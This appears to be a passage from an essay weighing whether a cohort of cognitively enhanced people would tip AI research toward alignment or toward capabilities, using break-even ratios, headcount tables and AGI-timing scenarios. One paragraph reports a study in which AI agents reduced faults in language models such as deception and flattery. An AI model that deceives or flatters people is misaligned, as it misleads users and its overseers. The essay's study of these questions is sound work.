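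Blue research would be the main remaining danger. Inspectors can find a large data center by its power use, heat and chip supply, but they can't easily find a theorist working on a laptop. Benson-Tilsen warns that enhancement could speed up this research more than its regulation, because theorists need difficult ideas while regulators mostly need time, explanation and political agreement. He compares the possible result to tax evasion and film piracy, which many people get away with despite enforcement.

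The people most likely to do forbidden theory would be those who loved the puzzles and thought the rules didn't apply to them. A high salary at an alignment institute might not tempt them, since they would already be working for little or nothing. Social disapproval might be more effective. Benson-Tilsen thinks stigma fails to deter Red research largely because the work pays so well, and an illegal theorist working alone would have no such pay to make up for losing their friends' respect.

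## What share of a cohort would have to choose alignment

An enhanced cohort could shift AI research toward alignment even if only 1 percent of its members chose alignment. The effect depends on the ratio of members who choose alignment to those who choose capabilities. At today's headcounts, alignment would keep its current share of AI researchers if it gained about one recruit for every 21 who went into capabilities research.

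### The break-even ratio

Let A be the number of people now working in alignment and C the number in capabilities. A cohort of N people sends a share a into alignment and a share c into capabilities, and each member does as much work as p ordinary researchers. Alignment gains on capabilities if

(A + pNa) / (C + pNc) > A / C

Multiplying both sides by both denominators gives AC + pNaC > AC + pNcA. The AC on each side cancels, and so does pN, which leaves

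a / c > A / C

The break-even ratio, A/C, doesn't depend on the cohort's size or its members' productivity, so these affect how far the balance moves but not which way. This holds only if members are equally productive in both fields. The ratio also doesn't depend on how many members become surgeons or traders.

The ratio matters because it affects how much alignment work gets done before AGI. Suppose developers will reach AGI after a fixed amount of capabilities work, W. That takes W/C years, and in that time alignment researchers do A × W/C years of work. Adding people to alignment raises this total, while adding people to capabilities lowers it by making AGI arrive sooner.

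For example, if A = 1,000 and C = 50,000, the break-even ratio is 1 to 50. If 20 percent of a cohort enter capabilities, 0.4 percent must enter alignment to keep the balance. In a cohort of 10,000, that means 2,000 people in capabilities and 40 in alignment, which brings the totals to 52,000 and 1,040, still 50 to 1.

### The ratio at current headcounts

The best count of capabilities researchers is now much more reliable than a guess from company size. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the firm Zeki Data tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies in August 2026. The figure leaves out universities and smaller firms, but it includes the companies' own alignment researchers and some engineers who do little research.

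The range of 750 to 1,350 people for alignment comes from adjusting the total of 604 in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) for growth and undercounting. That total includes 85 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted about 373 at those three companies and xAI. Using Olson's number would raise the total to about 890, though Olson may have defined safety more loosely.

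| Alignment | Capabilities | Break-even ratio | Alignment share needed if 20% enter capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 50,000 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 20,900 | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 1,350 | 20,900 | 6.5% | 1.3% |

Conference papers suggest a higher ratio. In one count, a language model sorted the papers accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2026 by title and abstract, and classed 8.3 percent as AI safety, or one for every 11 others. Many of the people who wrote the safety papers presumably publish on capabilities too.

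The third row is probably the best single guess. Whichever row is right, enhanced people who split between alignment and capabilities exactly as today's researchers do would leave the ratio between the two fields unchanged. The career objection therefore holds only if they would be less drawn to alignment, relative to capabilities, than the people already in AI, not merely if most of them would go elsewhere.

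Today's newcomers may well be below break-even. Alignment has been growing by about 21 percent a year, and a commenter on the field analysis puts growth in capabilities at 30 to 40 percent. On the third row's headcounts, alignment would add 210 people next year and capabilities 6,300 to 8,400, a ratio of 2.5 to 3.3 percent. An enhanced cohort that split the same way would make things slightly worse. If capabilities grew at 35 percent for five years and alignment stayed at 21 percent, the break-even ratio would fall to 2.8 percent. It would be easier for the cohort to pass only because alignment had fallen further behind, so passing it would fall far short of solving the problem.

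### Three scenarios for 10,000 people

The scenarios use 1,000 alignment researchers and 20,900 capabilities researchers. The last two columns show how much the ratio of alignment to capabilities changes if each enhanced person does the work of one or ten ordinary researchers.

| Scenario | Enter capabilities | Enter alignment | Change if p = 1 | Change if p = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,000 (20%) | 20 (0.2%) | down 7% | down 39% |
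| Middle | 1,000 (10%) | 50 (0.5%) | up 0.2% | up 1.5% |
| High | 500 (5%) | 200 (2%) | up 17% | up 142% |

The capabilities headcount is close to a measurement, the alignment headcount is an estimate, and the shares and productivity are guesses. About 24 percent of SMPY's profoundly gifted members had published in science, engineering or mathematics by age 50, which sets a loose ceiling for the shares. The low scenario puts nearly that share of the cohort in AI research alone, which is possible if AI absorbs much of science but would be extraordinary by past standards.

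A funder facing the low scenario could restore the balance by persuading 76 more people to choose alignment or by keeping about 1,580 people out of capabilities. Recruiting for alignment looks like a much better use of money, at least until there are no more alignment jobs for the recruits.

### If newcomers add less in one field than the other

Twice as many researchers rarely make twice as much progress, because they duplicate one another's work. Economists often allow for this by raising research effort to a power below 1. Suppose that 1 percent more people brings α percent more progress in alignment and β percent more in capabilities. For a fairly small cohort, alignment then gains ground when

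a / c > (β / α) × (A / C)

Benson-Tilsen thinks α is the smaller number. He writes in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that a new training method works with many architectures and datasets, so one idea in capabilities leads to several more, and many teams can pursue them at once. An advance in alignment is more often a reason why some class of solutions can't work. Newcomers have to learn these reasons before they know where to look, and until then they mostly repeat old mistakes.

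Computing power has the opposite effect because it lowers β. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show that if a lab spends its money efficiently, an input's share of the budget equals the percentage gain in research effort from 1 percent more of that input. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models, which would make β about one third. The table applies this value to the 4.8 percent ratio, using invented values of α.

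| α (alignment) | β (capabilities) | Alignment recruits needed per 1,000 in capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 16 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 96 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 32 |

Nobody has estimated α. If it were below one third, the computing bottleneck would no longer be enough to offset alignment's own diminishing returns.

### How tightly computing power limits capabilities

The one-third figure assumes a middling case, in which a lab can partly make up for scarce computers by hiring more people. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how far labs can do this, using changes in four labs' mix of staff and computing between 2014 and 2024 as wages rose relative to the price of computing. The result depends almost entirely on the model. When the model counts raw computing power, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, and anything above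 1 means people can replace computers fairly easily. When it counts the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, the elasticity is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero means extra people are useless without extra experiments.

The study has only 27 observations and some rough inputs, so it can't settle which is right. If the second were right, many enhanced people could join the labs without speeding them up much, and almost any number entering alignment would be a gain.

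That would be too comforting. Labs keep buying computers, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the new AI computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months. The first few enhanced recruits could matter a lot by choosing better experiments, even if the next thousand added little. Blue research also needs hardly any computing.

### If alignment needs a few exceptional people

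Benson-Tilsen also argues that alignment gains most from extremely smart people, while capabilities research can also use somewhat smart ones. If so, the assumption of equal productivity no longer holds, and the size of the cohort matters again.

Suppose that only people with an IQ of 190 or more, a threshold invented for this example, can make progress on the hard part of alignment. A cohort of 10,000 with an average IQ of 150 and the ordinary spread would contain about 38 such people. If 1 percent of the cohort, or 100 people, chose alignment, the expected number of useful recruits would be 0.4, and the chance of getting at least one would be about one in three. All 2,000 of the people who went into capabilities in the low scenario could contribute there. The cohort would therefore pass the simple break-even test but would still most likely do harm.

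A cohort ten times larger would raise the expected number to about 4. Raising the average from 150 to 160 would bring the expected number to 2.3 without any more children, because the number of people above a distant threshold rises steeply as the average gets closer to it. So if Benson-Tilsen is right about alignment, a program should prefer large gains for fewer people to modest gains for many. Cheap, mild enhancement, which will be available first, is the worst case for alignment.

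### If AI systems do most of the research

By the time enhanced children start work, most researchers in both fields may be AI systems, and labs are aiming for this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share filing as a plan to build its business around AI that improves AI, and as a warning that the company will otherwise lose to its rivals.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI progress is to accelerating without additional people or computers. They calculate that making algorithms about 15 percent more efficient raises a model by one point on an index of AI capabilities. For progress to keep accelerating, each point must make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that each point has raised productivity by roughly 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and that this figure is rising.

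Some alignment research is already automated. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten faults in language models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help. But each of the ten faults has a public benchmark for testing fixes, and no such benchmark exists for the philosophical problems that enhancement is supposed to solve.

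Human headcounts would then matter much less. If AI systems did the work of a million capabilities researchers and 50,000 alignment researchers, the 1,050 people who enter AI in the middle scenario would add about 0.1 percent to each side. Moving 1 percent of the capabilities effort to alignment would add the equivalent of 10,000 researchers, raising alignment's total by a fifth. An enhanced person who decided how a lab or government used its computers could therefore do far more for alignment than one who did research, and the break-even calculation would apply to computing budgets instead of careers.

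### Why an equal speed-up could still do harm

A cohort that exactly meets the break-even ratio speeds up both fields by the same proportion. Suppose that at the present pace AGI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 30. If enhanced people double the pace of both, AGI arrives in 10 years and the solution in 15. AGI arrives first in both cases, but a treaty that takes 15 years to negotiate would be ready in time only at the present pace.

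Law and public understanding would probably not speed up as much as research, since they depend less on difficult ideas. Benson-Tilsen adds that voters and legislators, nearly all of them unenhanced, will have to get used to an alarming idea and decide how to respond. Persuading an AI researcher to give up a career takes patience and sympathy, which a higher IQ may not provide.

Public attention can shift quickly. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public interest surged within days and grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. It's much less clear that legislation can keep up with a research program running at twice the speed.

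The same example also gives a reason to favor an equal speed-up. The gap between AGI and a solution shrinks from 10 years to 5, so governments would need to hold back AGI for only half as long. Faster research on both sides helps if governments can already impose a halt but can't keep it up for decades, and hurts if they still need years to agree on one. On this point, supporters of enhancement who want a halt first have a stronger case than those who would go ahead without one.

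A halt would also change the break-even ratio. If it left 1,000 people in alignment and 2,000 doing capabilities theory out of regulators' sight, the ratio would be 1 to 2. Fifty alignment recruits would then offset only 100 new theorists, compared with about 1,000 without a halt. A halt would have to keep nearly all the cohort out of forbidden research, not just out of the big labs.

There is also a case for speed in general. The philosopher Nick Bostrom separates state risks, which build up while the world stays in a dangerous condition, from step risks, which come with a particular transition. Nuclear war is a state risk, and reaching AGI earlier would leave fewer years in which one could happen. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to his book, Bostrom thinks the state risks are low compared with the step risk from AI, so hurrying to reduce them is not worth a more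 dangerous transition. The guide adds that speed looks better to anyone who gives special weight to people now alive, since advanced technology might save some of them from dying.

Benson-Tilsen expects enhancement to help more than these calculations suggest, partly because of the people who enter neither field. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* he argues that many people want AGI because it might cure diseases and make everyone richer. There would be less reason to risk building it if millions of enhanced people were already curing cancer. But that would take far more than 10,000 people, and companies that expect to profit from AGI might still pursue it even if medicine was doing well.
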